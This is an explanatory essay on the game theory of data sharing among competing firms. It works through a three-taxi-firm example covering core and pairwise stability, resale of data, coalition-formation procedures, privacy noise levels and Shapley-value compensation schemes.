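Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, study networks in which any two players are either linked or not. Both players must agree to form a link, but either can end it. They call a network pairwise stable if no player would gain by ending one of its links and no two unlinked players could form a link that helps one of them without hurting the other.

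If a link between two taxi firms means they give each other all their own data, three firms can form eight networks. The table gives each firm's payoff index, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1.

| Links | A | B | C | A change that would upset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.7 | −13.7 | −28.7 | A and B link |
| A–B | 2.2 | 2.2 | −37.8 | None |
| A–C | −2.5 | −25.0 | −2.5 | A and B link |
| B–C | −16.6 | −6.3 | −6.3 | A and B link |
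| A–B, A–C | −2.2 | −7.2 | −9.7 | A drops C |
| A–B, B–C | −6.5 | −1.5 | −12.2 | B drops C |
| A–C, B–C | −8.5 | −11.7 | −1.0 | A and B link |
| All three | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | None |

The single link between A and B and the full network are both pairwise stable. Yet the full network is not in the core, because A and B would both gain by dropping C together. It is still pairwise stable because that test considers only one change at a time, and neither firm gains by dropping C alone. If A alone drops C, A loses C's 60 units while C still has B's data, and A's index falls from −5.0 to −6.5. If B alone drops C, B's index falls to −7.2.

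Jackson and Wolinsky point out the same gap in their own model of researchers choosing co-authors. If two researchers could drop all their other co-authors at once and keep working together, no network in that model would be stable. Jackson and Wolinsky deliberately chose a weak test of stability because many of their results show that efficient networks fail even this test.

Pairwise stability is stricter than the core in one respect. Under pairwise stability, a firm can add a partner and keep its old ones, whereas under the core, a group that blocks an outcome cuts its ties with everyone else. B can therefore upset its own arrangement with C by linking to A as well.

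Payments change the result. If B linked to C while keeping its link to A, B would lose 3.7 points and C would gain 25.6, so C could easily pay B to agree. In the version of pairwise stability that allows such payments for new links, the full network is the only stable one.

### Passing data on

All these calculations assume that B doesn't pass A's data to C. Suppose A and C have no link but B is linked to both. If B passes on A's 100 units, C gains 8.3 points, while A and B lose 2.4 each. C could pay B enough to cover its loss, and A would get nothing. If every firm passed on whatever it received, any chain of links would amount to a full pool, and A would have no reason to bargain over giving C only 29 per cent of its data.

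Resale also lowers the price that the original owner can charge. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, consider a seller and two buyers who each value a piece of information at 1. If buyers can't resell it, the seller and each buyer split the gain equally, so the seller earns 1/2 from each.

If the buyers can resell the data, the first sale creates a second seller. A seller who holds out for a good price may then lose the remaining buyer to the other seller, while that buyer loses almost nothing by waiting, at least if the parties meet often. The second buyer's price therefore falls towards zero. Buyers expect this, so each would rather buy second, and the first sale may also bring in almost nothing. The original seller can earn at most about 1/2 in total, by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has bought.

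Ali and colleagues show that collecting payment in advance solves the problem. The seller first sells one buyer a worthless token, then sells the information to the other buyer for about 1/2. The token holder then gets the information almost free. Buyers will pay nearly 1/2 for the token because whoever lacks it has to buy the information first. The seller ends up with about as much as if nobody could resell.

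Their buyers don't compete with each other, so a buyer loses nothing by reselling. But B loses by strengthening C, so it would want at least 2.4 points for A's data. Competition between buyers therefore limits resale but doesn't prevent it in this case.

Firms may be able to use technical means to prevent a partner from forwarding their records. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a partner sends its model to be trained on the records and gets back only gradients (the corrections to make to the model), never the records themselves. B then has none of A's records to forward, although it could still let C use the model it trained on them.

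### Swapping one for one

So far the firms have had fixed amounts of data, but they may collect less if they expect to get it from others. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) study this problem for organisations that can't pay each other, such as hospitals that may not sell patient records. Each organisation chooses how much data to collect, at a constant cost per unit, and extra data becomes less useful the more it has. Under their contract, each pair swaps data one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts, as in the first table above.

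To see why this helps, suppose three identical firms have the benefit curve of the taxi example with β = 1, and each would collect 90 units alone. If they share everything unconditionally, they stop at 90 units in total, because another unit isn't worth its cost to the firm that would collect it. Under one-for-one exchange, a firm that collects one unit less also loses one unit from each partner. The firms can therefore sustain 52 units each, or 156 in total, which maximises their joint benefit after costs.

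The three firms could also get stuck at 30 units each. If the other two stop at 30, a firm that collects more gets nothing extra in return. Every level between 30 and 52 is an equilibrium, and all three firms prefer the highest. Hakim and colleagues prove that there is always a best equilibrium of this kind, even when firms differ. To find it, they ask which firm would stop collecting first even if all the others kept matching it. They fix that firm's amount and repeat the question for the rest.

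They also show that no other set of collection levels under the contract would make one firm better off without hurting another. This result covers only how much firms collect, but in their model, copying the unmatched part of the data to every firm after collection would still increase the total benefit.

To calculate the best equilibrium, a coordinator has to know each firm's costs and benefits. Firms have no reason to lie about these if the coordinator can enforce its recommendations. It can do so by giving nothing to a firm that contributes less than recommended, and no extra credit to one that contributes more.

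Without enforcement, a firm can gain by lying about how much data it needs. In one example, firm 1 needs 10 records and firm 2 needs 8, and each record costs 1 to collect. If both tell the truth, the coordinator tells firm 1 to collect 6 and firm 2 to collect 4. If firm 1 pretends to need no data, the coordinator tells firm 2 to collect all 8 it needs. Firm 1 then collects 5, swaps them for 5 of firm 2's, and gets its 10 records at a cost of 5 instead of 6.

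Some pairs may be unable to trade, for legal or competitive reasons. One firm's effort can then hurt another that it doesn't trade with. If C collects more, B may need to collect less, and A, which trades only with B, gets less data. There may no longer be one equilibrium that every firm prefers, but a modified version of the procedure still finds an equilibrium that can't be improved for one firm without hurting another.

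The model treats all records as interchangeable, genuine and free of overlap, and it leaves out competition for customers. In the taxi example, one-for-one exchange gives A, B and C indices of −3.6, −4.9 and −8.6. All three do better than with no sharing, whereas under full pooling A does slightly worse. But A and B do better still, with 2.8 and 0.3, if they swap one for one and leave C out. The contract makes sharing more attractive to A, but A still has a reason to exclude C.

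### Stable exchanges without competition

Without competition or sharing costs, full sharing is stable, as in the taxi model at γ = 0. In *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024) prove that in this setting some stable exchange is also fair, in that it rewards each participant in proportion to its contribution to the total benefit. They assume that benefits change continuously with data and never fall as data is added.

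Song and colleagues add a cost of sharing. A firm's payoff is its benefit from the data it receives minus the cost of the data it gives, and doesn't depend on what other firms have. They prove that a stable exchange always exists if benefits are concave, meaning that returns to data diminish, and costs are convex, meaning that each further share costs at least as much as the last. Costs would be convex if, for example, a firm shared its least sensitive records first.

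Their proof uses the timetables from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, adapted to firms that can't pay each other. For example, a timetable in which each of three firms spends half the year with each partner is replaced with a single exchange among all three, where each firm gives each partner half of what it would have given in their pair.

Returns diminish, so receiving half of each partner's contribution is worth at least as much as the average of receiving all of one and all of the other. Giving both partners half-shares also costs no more than the average of giving each a full share in turn, because costs are convex. All the firms together can therefore match whatever the pairs offer. The same averaging works for any timetable, so a theorem Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 guarantees that the core is non-empty.

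The averaging step in the argument fails when firms compete. When A and B pair up in the taxi market, part of their gain comes from C having no access to their data. In the averaged exchange, C gets half of the data each would have given it, so that part of the gain disappears.

The argument also fails if either condition isn't met, even with only three firms and no competition. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a dataset is useless unless a firm gets nearly all of it, and no firm can afford to share with two partners. The table gives each firm's payoff from pairing with another.

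| Pair | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |

In every pair, one member would rather partner with the firm left out, which prefers any partner to none. If the firms instead shared in a ring, each giving to the next, one would have a payoff of −0.125 and would quit. Splitting data between two partners is not a workable compromise, because half a dataset is worthless here.

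The result also fails if benefits remain proportional to data but costs are concave, so that sharing a little data costs almost as much as sharing all of it. This may be the more realistic problem, because a legal review or a secure connection costs much the same whether a firm sends a thousand records or a million.

### Finding a stable exchange

Firms can know that a stable exchange exists without knowing what it is. Song and colleagues show that finding one is PPAD-hard even when both conditions hold, which means it's at least as hard as a family of problems that includes calculating Nash equilibria. These problems always have a solution, but computer scientists know no method that finds one quickly in every case. If the conditions fail, even deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard. Checking a proposed exchange can also be slow, because any group of firms might object. Three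 firms can form 7 groups, but 27 firms can form about 134 million.

These results concern the worst case as the number of firms grows, so they matter little to three taxi firms. With more firms in mind, Song and colleagues tested a method based on Scarf's proof. They simulated up to 27 participants, each of whom wanted to estimate delays along a route through a real road network. They considered only groups of three. With 27 participants, the search took 38 seconds on average. Listing the exchanges that each group could achieve took much longer, up to 2.7 hours.

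The solutions were also approximate. A group might still have gained up to 0.1 per member by breaking away, which is a fairly loose tolerance, since perfect information about one road was worth at most 0.25. The simulation suggests that a few dozen firms could calculate a rough answer, provided that only small groups are likely to break away.

### When every customer picks the most accurate firm

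Tang and colleagues again assume that firms compete for customers, who choose between them based on the accuracy of their predictions. Firms exchange fractions of their data, and more data makes a firm's predictions more accurate. They define stability as in the α-core, and the worst outsiders can do to a deviating coalition is pool all their data.

In the first version, every customer goes to the most accurate firm, and firms that tie for first place divide the customers equally. This is the fiercest competition possible, yet a stable exchange always exists, provided that accuracy changes continuously and never falls with more data. The proof constructs one:

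1. For each group, find the internal exchange that brings all its members to the highest accuracy they can reach together. Keep the group only if the outsiders couldn't beat that accuracy by pooling everything they have.
2. Work out each member's share of the customers, allowing for any outsiders who tie with the group.
3. Choose the group with the highest share per member. If several have the same share, choose the largest.
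4. Let that group carry out its exchange, and let the remaining firms pool their data among themselves.

No group can block the result. If a blocking group included a member of the chosen group, that member would need a higher share than any group can offer. If it included no such member, the two groups would have to be equally accurate. The rule would then have chosen the two groups combined instead, because together they would have offered the same share with more members.

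If accuracy in the running example depends only on how much data a firm can use, any two firms can pool their data and beat the third, so no firm can win alone. Each member of a pair gets half the customers, whereas all three firms together would get a third each. So every pair is stable, including the pair of B and C that leaves out A. To win B over, A would have to offer it more than half the customers. B would then have to be more accurate than A, and A would get no customers.

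If A had 150 units instead of 100, it could beat B and C even when they pooled their 140. It would then share nothing and serve the whole market.

### When customers respond gradually

In practice, some customers stay with a slightly worse firm out of habit or because they prefer its app. In Tang and colleagues' second version, each firm's market share rises smoothly with its accuracy, so a firm that isn't the best still gets some customers. In this version, a stable exchange may not exist.

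In a simple example with three identical firms, each firm's accuracy equals the number of datasets it receives from others, and customers respond linearly, so market shares are proportional to accuracy. If firms 1 and 2 exchange all their data, they each get half the market and firm 3 gets nothing. Firm 3 can then offer firm 1 all its data in return for a tenth of firm 1's, provided firm 1 stops sharing with firm 2. Firm 1's accuracy stays at 1, while firm 3's rises to 0.1 and firm 2's falls to zero. Firm 1's market share therefore rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and firm 3's from zero to 9. Firm 2, whose share has fallen to zero, can then make a similar offer.

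When customers all choose the best firm, this offer fails because 0.1 of a dataset wins firm 3 no customers.

In the taxi example, the pool of A and B was stable when firms had to share everything or nothing, but the same kind of offer breaks it up. C could offer A all 60 of its units in return for 10 of A's, on condition that A stops sharing with B.

| Exchange | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pool everything | 2.2 | 2.2 | −37.8 |
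| C gives A all its data for 10 units | 3.9 | −18.6 | −25.0 |
| B gives A all its data for 40 units | 4.4 | −5.6 | −35.6 |

C would gain even by giving A all its data for free if that separated A from B. B can outbid C's first offer, as the last row shows, but the resulting agreement isn't stable either, because C could then offer B all its data for 40 units if B drops A. That would raise B's index to −4.0 and C's to −14.3.

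No table of fractions is stable for these three firms if they can't pay each other. C must end up with no more than about 76 units of usable data, or A and B will leave together. B must end up with no more than about 137, or A and C will leave together. But within those limits, B and C could leave together. They hold 140 units between them, so they could choose terms that make both better off by giving each slightly more usable data than before, while A would have only its own 100 units. Tsoy and Konstantinov's guarantee of a stable structure therefore depends on firms sharing everything with their partners. Flexible terms let two firms reach deals they would otherwise miss, but with three firms they also give an outsider more ways to break up a deal.

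### How far from stable

Tang and colleagues measure instability by an approximation factor, β, which is unrelated to the learning exponent. For example, an exchange is stable up to a factor of 1.5 if no group can multiply every member's market share by more than 1.5. A factor of 1 means exact stability.

For three identical firms and a linear response, the lowest factor any exchange can achieve is exactly 1.5, and full exchange achieves it. Under full exchange, each firm has a third of the market, and two firms that leave together get half each, 1.5 times as much. When only firms 1 and 2 exchange data, the factor is higher because firm 3's offer can almost double firm 1's share.

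This calculation assumes that a firm's own data adds nothing to its accuracy, so a firm without partners gets no customers. That exaggerates the reward for excluding a firm. If a firm's own dataset counts as much as a partner's, two firms that leave have accuracy 2 each against 1 for the third. Each then gets 40 per cent of customers instead of 33, so the factor falls to 1.2.

In larger markets, the assumption matters less because a firm's own data is a small part of the total. With n firms and a linear response, a group of k firms that leaves a full exchange multiplies its members' shares by

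n(k − 1) / [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)]

Its largest value is 1.33 for four firms and 1.25 for five. As the number of firms grows, this approaches (√2 + 1)/2, or about 1.207, and the group with the most to gain contains about 71 per cent of the firms. A full exchange among many firms could therefore hold together if each firm that left lost at least 17 per cent of the business it would otherwise have after leaving. With three firms, the loss would have to be at least a third.

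The factor rises as customers become more sensitive to accuracy. If market share depends on the square of accuracy, the large-market limit is 1.33, and it approaches 2 as sensitivity increases further. Yet stability returns when all customers choose the best firm. Even very sensitive customers otherwise leave a worse firm with a small share of the market, and in the model an excluded firm will give away all its data to get such a share. In practice, the cost of arranging the deal would probably deter the firm.

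### Splitting profits equally

An excluded firm's offer works because the partner who accepts it keeps nearly all the gain. Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange exists again if every group, including any that breaks away, must split its revenue equally among its members.

Suppose the taxi firms' market shares are proportional to the data they can use. If A and B pool their data, they get 43 per cent each and C gets 14. If C instead gave A all its data in exchange for 10 units, A's share would rise to 52 per cent and C's to 23. But if A and C had to split their combined 74 per cent equally, A would refuse, because it would get only 37 per cent, less than it gets by pooling with B.

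The procedure for finding the stable arrangement starts by choosing the group whose members would get the most each if they pooled and split their revenue while everyone else pooled against them. It then sets that group aside and repeats with the remaining firms. In any group that later considers leaving, the member whom the procedure placed first has no reason to leave, because the departing group was also available when that member was placed and offered it no more than the group chosen.

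For the taxi firms, the procedure pairs A with B and leaves C alone. Equal splitting makes C's exclusion stable.

It also requires someone to enforce the rule on firms that break away. Without enforcement, C could offer A an unequal split, and A could accept. Competitors who divide their revenue would also have less reason to compete on price, and a competition authority might well treat them as a cartel.

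### A simulation with housing data

Tang and colleagues tested their ideas on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records of house values and eight other features, such as income and location. They divided it among simulated firms, giving each a few of the features for some of the records. Predicting house values required all eight features, and each firm's accuracy was limited by the kind of data it had least of.

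In the market where all customers choose the best firm, finding the right group can be hard in the worst case, even approximately. The shortcut used instead starts with all the firms and repeatedly removes the least accurate one, keeping track of the smallest group that could still beat any group of outsiders. With 12 to 30 firms, this took less than 0.015 seconds.

In 30 trials with 12 firms, using estimates from the housing data, the shortcut found a stable exchange every time. With random numbers in place of those estimates, it found one in 89 per cent of 200 trials. The second test is probably a better guide to how well the shortcut would work elsewhere, because the firms in the first were created by randomly dividing the same records and so varied less.

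They also tried customers who respond gradually, again with 12 firms, and measured how far full exchange was from being stable. As in the theory, the approximation factor rose as customers became more sensitive to accuracy. These tests show that a computer can find a stable exchange quickly when one exists, but not that firms negotiating for themselves would reach it, since the simulated firms never made or rejected an offer.

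## How the rules of negotiation decide who shares

An analyst can use the core to judge whether an arrangement would last, but not to work out how firms would reach it. That takes a model of the negotiation that specifies who makes offers, who can refuse them and what happens after a refusal. Tsoy and Konstantinov note that such a model often has a single solution, but that the solution depends on the procedure. They describe three procedures, and A, B and C end up in a different arrangement under each. In all three, firms pool all their data or none of it and can't pay each other.

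### Proposals in order of size

Suppose the largest firm makes the first offer. It can propose each possible group that includes it, one at a time, and the firms it invites answer in order of size. If they all accept, the group forms and its members leave the negotiation. If any firm refuses, the largest firm makes another offer. Once it has formed a group or run out of offers, the next largest remaining firm makes offers in the same way.

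Tsoy and Konstantinov solve the game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works towards the first. Suppose A has run out of offers and is alone. B then proposes a pool to C, because pooling would raise B's index from −13.7 to −6.3. C accepts, since refusing would leave it at −28.7. This leaves A with an index of −16.6.

If A has only one offer left, a pool of all three, B and C would accept it, because −5.0 is better than the −6.3 they would get without A. If A could still propose a pool with C alone, C would accept that too, and A and C would get −2.5 each. So if B refuses A's first offer, A pools with C, and B gets −25.0. B therefore accepts the first offer, and A and B pool and get 2.2 each.

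A speaks first, but the order doesn't matter here because A and B each do better together than in any other arrangement. Either would accept the other's offer and turn C down.

The procedure also removes the implausible threat that the α-core allowed, so with 1,000, 100 and 10 units, the largest firm stays alone.

Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated this procedure for markets of three to five firms. For each setting, they ran 10,000 simulations in which they drew the size of each firm's dataset at random from a bell curve, solved the game exactly and recorded the average number of firms per group. In every set-up, the average group was smaller when products were more similar (higher γ) and when the learning task was easier (higher β).

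The running example follows the same pattern. When γ is below about 0.22, A proposes a pool of all three, so the average group has three firms. Above that, A and B leave C out, and the average falls to 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if B and C left A out, so you can't tell from the average which firms share. The simulations use the same market model as the theorems, so they extend the two-firm result to more firms but don't test it against real behaviour.

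### Two kinds of treaty

The firms could instead vote on a treaty. Suppose it takes effect only if every firm signs, and otherwise nobody shares. All firms earn the same under full pooling, so the one with the most to lose is the one that earns most without it, which is the largest. It signs if

(2 + γ(m − 2)) × its own cost saving > γ × the sum of its rivals' cost savings

For A, the left side is 16.3 points and the right side is 16.7. A refuses because it would get −5.0, slightly worse than the −4.7 it gets when nobody shares. Its refusal leaves B 8.7 points worse off and C 23.7 points worse off.

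This result is fragile. A would sign if it held 98 units instead of 100, if γ were 0.75 or if β were 1/2. C could also persuade A to sign with a side payment of less than half a point. Most importantly, the result assumes that no other deal is possible once the treaty fails. If A expected B and C to pool their data without it, A would sign to avoid ending up at −16.6.

Now suppose the treaty is open, so that whoever signs shares with the other signatories and whoever doesn't sign stays alone. If B and C sign, they improve their models with or without A. Signing still saves A 16.3 points, as before, but A loses only 4.8 points from the extra help it gives B and C, so it signs. B and C also prefer signing to being the only firm outside, so all three pool their data.

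Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since a firm that signs alone has no one to share with. But it isn't very convincing, because each of the three firms does at least as well by signing as by not signing, whatever the other two do, and strictly better if either of them signs.

| Procedure | Who pools | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals in order of size | A and B | 2.2 | 2.2 | −37.8 | −33.3 |
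| Treaty that needs every signature | Nobody | −4.7 | −13.7 | −28.7 | −47.0 |
| Treaty open to any signatory | All three | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |

The open treaty has the highest total, but it is the worst of the three for A. A and B would like a treaty that only they could sign, but an open treaty takes away their power to exclude C. The firms would therefore probably disagree about the procedure before they started to negotiate.

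The treaties resemble two of the assumptions about outsiders used to define the core. If one firm rejects the unanimous treaty, each of the others acts alone, as in the γ-core. If one firm stays out of the open treaty, the others stay together, as in the δ-core.

(The inequalities that Tsoy and Konstantinov print for the two treaties match their own profit formula only at γ = 1. At γ = 0.8, the printed version would have A sign the unanimous treaty, while the profit formula has it refuse.)

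### Large firms propose, small firms sign

In general, a firm gains by joining an open treaty that already has k signatories if

(2 + γ(m − 2)) × its own cost saving > γk × the saving of each signatory

When β = 1, a firm wants to join a pool if the square of the ratio of the signatories' combined data to its own exceeds γk/(2 + γ(m − 2)). This threshold is always below 1 because k is at most m − 1, so a firm always wants to join a pool that has at least as much data as it does.

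Tsoy and Konstantinov show that if a firm signs in equilibrium, every firm with less data signs too, so any firms that stay out are the largest. When firms make proposals in order of size, the firms left out tend to be small instead.

The two procedures can produce different coalitions. Suppose A has 200 units of data, while B and C still have 80 and 60. Under the open treaty, A would join only if B and C together held at least 76 per cent as much data as A. They hold 70 per cent, so they sign without A. Under proposals in order of size, A pools with B and leaves C out.

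| A has 200 units | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pools | 9.3 | −17.7 | −32.7 |
| A and B pool (proposals) | 6.2 | 6.2 | −41.0 |
| B and C pool (open treaty) | −2.6 | −10.3 | −10.3 |

A would be best off if nobody shared data, but neither procedure leads to that result. When A proposes first, it pools data with B mainly to stop B from pooling with C.

Open treaties matter most when many firms are similar in size, because the firms in a large pool of equals tend to exclude the last one. An open treaty prevents this, and every firm wants to sign once one other firm has signed.

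### Who speaks after a refusal

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's procedure, the largest firm keeps the right to propose when a rival rejects its offer. In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Bloch (1996) studies a similar game in which the player who refuses makes the next proposal. As before, groups are permanent once they form, and a fixed rule determines what each member earns.

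This small change can leave the game without a solution of the usual kind. In one of Bloch's examples, player a most wants to pair with b, b with c, and c with a, and each prefers either partner to being alone. Bloch looks for an equilibrium in stationary strategies, in which players consider only the current offer and the groups that have already formed.

Suppose firms a and b pair up. Firm b would accept a's offer only if c would turn b down, and c would turn b down only if a would then accept c's offer. But a has no reason to accept c's offer if b always accepts a's. The same problem arises for every other pair. The problem would disappear if a could keep making offers, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's procedure. Firm b couldn't safely refuse, because a would turn to c, which would accept at once.

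The taxi firms can't have such circular preferences when they pool everything, because both members of a pool earn the same. For a to prefer b to c, the pool of a and b must earn each member more than the pool of a and c. The other two preferences require the pool of a and c to earn each member more than the pool of b and c, and the pool of b and c to earn each member more than the pool of a and b. These three conditions can't all hold at once. Circular preferences can arise only when partners divide their gains unequally, for example by sharing different amounts of data.

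The outcomes of Bloch's game can differ from those in the core. Bloch gives an example in which the game and the α-core each have solutions but none in common. In the game, groups that have already formed can't react to a later move, which makes some deviations easier, but players also can't leave as a group, which makes others harder. In *Sequential Coalition Formation and the Core in the Presence of Externalities*, Kóczy (2006) modifies Bloch's game so that the outcomes that don't depend on who proposes first are the same as those in the pessimistic version of Kóczy's core.

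### Bargaining over groups and payments together

In Ray and Vohra's *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (1999), players negotiate at the same time over who joins and how to divide the proceeds. The first player to refuse an offer makes the next one, and each refusal delays everyone. A group's income can depend on which other groups form later, so an offer has to state how its members would divide the income in each case. Ray and Vohra prove that a stationary equilibrium always exists if proposers can choose at random which group to approach.

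When players can pay each other, who proposes first can affect which group forms. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, players 1 and 2 can earn 3 together, all three can earn 4, and no other group earns anything. If player 1 or 2 proposes first, those two form a group and leave player 3 out. If player 3 proposes first, it offers the other two about 1.5 each, which is what they would get without it, and keeps the remaining 1.

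The taxi firms are in a similar position if they can make side payments and lose little by waiting. If A or B starts, A and B pool and get about 2.2 each. If C starts, it can offer A a pool and a payment of 4.7 points. A accepts because this also gives it 2.2. C ends up with −7.2 instead of −37.8, and B gets −25.0. C could also pay both rivals to form a pool of all three, but it would then end up with −19.4.

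So even when the firms can pay each other, they don't reach the arrangement with the highest total, whichever firm starts. This result depends partly on the fixed order of speaking and the rule that groups are permanent. Zhang and Xue (2012) keep permanent groups but replace the fixed order with a bidding procedure that determines both proposals and payments. They find that this makes an efficient outcome easier to reach.

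### Stalling and holding out

A player may also make an offer that it knows the others will refuse, so that they form a group without it. Ray and Vohra give an example with five players. If four of them form a group, they earn 6 together, or 1.5 each, while the fifth earns 2. In one equilibrium, a player stalls until the other four form a group. In another, two players stall until the other three settle for about 1 each, and the two then form a pair and get about 4 each.

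Firms have a similar reason to stay out of cartels. Bloch, and later Ray and Vohra, study identical Cournot competitors who can form groups that set output together. When there are up to four firms, they all join one cartel. When there are more, a few commit to staying out, and the rest form a cartel because they still gain from it.

In a market of ten firms with no costs, where the price is 1 minus total output, one firm stays out of the cartel and earns 0.11, while each of the nine members earns only 0.012. The nine stay together because each would earn less, 0.008, if all ten competed. A second firm would also like to leave, but the remaining eight would then do better by competing than by keeping the cartel. The second firm would therefore earn only 0.008 if it left, so it stays.

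None of the taxi firms has a reason to stall in this way, because a data pool hurts outsiders. A gets −16.6 if it waits for B and C to pool, far less than it gets by making an acceptable offer. When A has 200 units, it stays out of the open treaty only because signing would strengthen its rivals further. This isn't free riding, since A would earn more if the treaty didn't exist.

### When members choose how much noise to add

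The procedures so far determine who is in a group, but not the quality of the data members contribute. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies members who protect their privacy by adding random noise to their data before sharing it.

Each player has one data point and wants to estimate the average of the population it came from. A player alone must use its own point, with variance σ². Players can also join a single group, which averages its members' noisy points. The noise provides differential privacy at a level ε, which means that changing one member's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

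In a group of k members, member i bears a burden of

σ²/k + (2/k²) × (sum over members of 1/ε_j²) + c_i × k^α × ε_i

The first two terms are the errors in the shared estimate caused by the limited number of data points and by the noise. The third is the privacy harm to the member, where c_i measures how much the member cares about privacy. The exponent α, which is unrelated to the α-core, describes how the privacy risk changes with the size of the group. If α = 0, size doesn't affect the risk. α is negative if members' data is hidden within a combined result, and positive if each additional member might leak or misuse the data.

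If every member has the same privacy cost c and chooses its own level, it sets

ε = (4 / (c × k^(2+α)))^(1/3)

The level that minimises the group's total burden is higher by a factor of k^(1/3). Each member adds too much noise because that member gets all the extra privacy, while all k members suffer from the less accurate estimate.

The loss can be large. With 1,000 members, σ² = 1, α = 0 and c = 0.001, the best common level is about 1.6, which gives each member a burden of 0.0034. If members choose for themselves, they set a level of about 0.16, and the burden is 0.081, about 24 times as high. That is still much lower than the burden of 1 that each would bear alone. But with these values of σ², α and c, once the group has more than about 86 members, each newcomer makes the estimate less accurate, because everyone responds to a larger group by adding more noise.

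Bassily and colleagues then ask what happens as the number of players, k, becomes very large. If members choose their own noise, accuracy keeps improving only if the privacy risk falls faster than 1/√k. If a designer controls both membership and noise, accuracy keeps improving even when the risk rises, as long as it rises more slowly than √k.

In a compromise scheme, a designer sets one privacy level for everyone, but players decide for themselves whether to join. This does almost as well as full control. For large groups, and for risks that rise more slowly than √k, the total burden is at most (c_max/c_min)^(2/3) times what it is under full control, where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest privacy costs among the players. If the highest cost is eight times the lowest, the burden is at most four times as high.

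The compromise works because a member can no longer add a little more noise and make everyone else worse off, which is the choice that causes most of the damage. It can only accept the common noise level or leave, and leaving means giving up an estimate far better than its own.

The designer may still have to adjust the level to keep players in the group. In one of the paper's examples, four players have a privacy cost of 0.1 and a fifth has 0.4, with σ² = 1 and α = 0. The best common level for all five is 1.71, but the fifth player's burden would then be 1.02, so it would rather stay alone with a burden of 1. Lowering the level to 1.6 keeps it in the group and raises the total burden only from 3.05 to 3.06.

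These players don't compete with each other, so they have no reason to want their partners' estimates to be bad. Taxi firms have that reason because they are rivals. If each member of a pool received the others' records regardless of what it sent, it would do best to send nothing useful, because its contribution helps only its rivals. Competitors who sign a treaty therefore need to agree on what each contributes and have a way to check it. Bassily and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that a member has added noise as agreed, but such a proof would not show that the original records were genuine.

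## Dividing the gains and paying for data

Full pooling gives the three taxi firms their highest total, but A gains nothing from it unless somebody pays A. Under the Nash bargaining solution, two firms that can make side payments split their joint gain equally. With three or more firms, an equal split does not reflect how much each firm adds to the groups it could join. The Shapley value instead gives each firm its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the firms could join.

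### The Shapley value

Imagine that the firms join a pool one at a time, and each collects whatever its arrival adds to the group's total. A firm's takings then depend on when it joins, so Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in the early 1950s, averaged them over every possible order:

φ_i = sum over groups S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of firms, s is the number in group S, and v is the value a group can produce. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before firm i.

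Only this rule meets four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the firms produce together.
- Symmetry: two firms that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a firm that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the firms have two separate projects, dividing the proceeds of each and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing everything at once.

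The three taxi firms can join in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds −4.7 points, its index when nobody shares. If A joins after B alone, the total rises from −13.7 to 4.4, so A adds 18.1. If it joins after C alone, it adds 23.7. In the other two orders A comes last and adds −2.4. A's average over the six orders is 4.6, and the same calculation gives −3.7 for B and −15.9 for C. Pooling leaves each firm with −5.0 before any payments, so to bring each firm to its average, C pays 10.9 points, 9.6 to A and 1.3 to B.

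These figures assume that a firm on its own earns what it would if no firms shared data. If we assume instead that the other two pool their data, the shares become 4.0, −4.0 and −15.1, so the assumption matters little here.

Under the Shapley value, though, every pair of firms would gain by leaving out the third. A and B, for example, get 0.9 points between them and could have 4.4 without C. The core is empty, so under any division at least one pair would do better on its own.

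### Data games

The taxi calculation requires the profit of every possible group, which firms rarely know in practice. *Data games* (Dehez and Tellone, 2008) uses only the cost of replacing data. In its model, several firms need the same complete set of data for a project, and some of them already hold parts of it. A group's cost is what its members would have to spend today to reproduce the items none of them holds. All the firms together hold everything, so their joint cost is zero, and they only have to settle who compensates whom.

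Suppose t of n firms hold an item that would cost d to replace, and the firms join a group in random order. If the first firm lacks the item, it adds a cost of d, because the group now needs the item. Later firms without it add nothing, since one copy serves the whole group. The first owner to join removes the cost and gets credit for d. If an owner joins first, the cost never arises.

Each non-owner comes first in 1/n of the orders, so it pays d/n. The n − t non-owners therefore pay d(n − t)/n between them. The owners are in identical positions, so each receives

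d(n − t)/(nt)

By additivity, a firm that holds or needs several items adds up the payments for each. *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation* (Béal and Deschamps, 2014) describes the result as a common fund. Every firm, including the owners, pays 1/n of the cost of all the data into the fund, which then pays out the cost of each item in equal shares to the firms that hold it.

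Suppose four firms need a study that would cost €120,000 to repeat. If one firm has it, the other three pay €30,000 each and the owner receives €90,000. If two firms have it, the other two still pay €30,000 each, and each owner receives €30,000.

### Why a second owner can drive the price to zero

In a data game, a division is in the core if no group pays more than it would spend acting alone. A sole owner can collect any amount up to €120,000 from the three buyers combined. The limit applies to their combined payments because they could buy one new study for that amount and share it.

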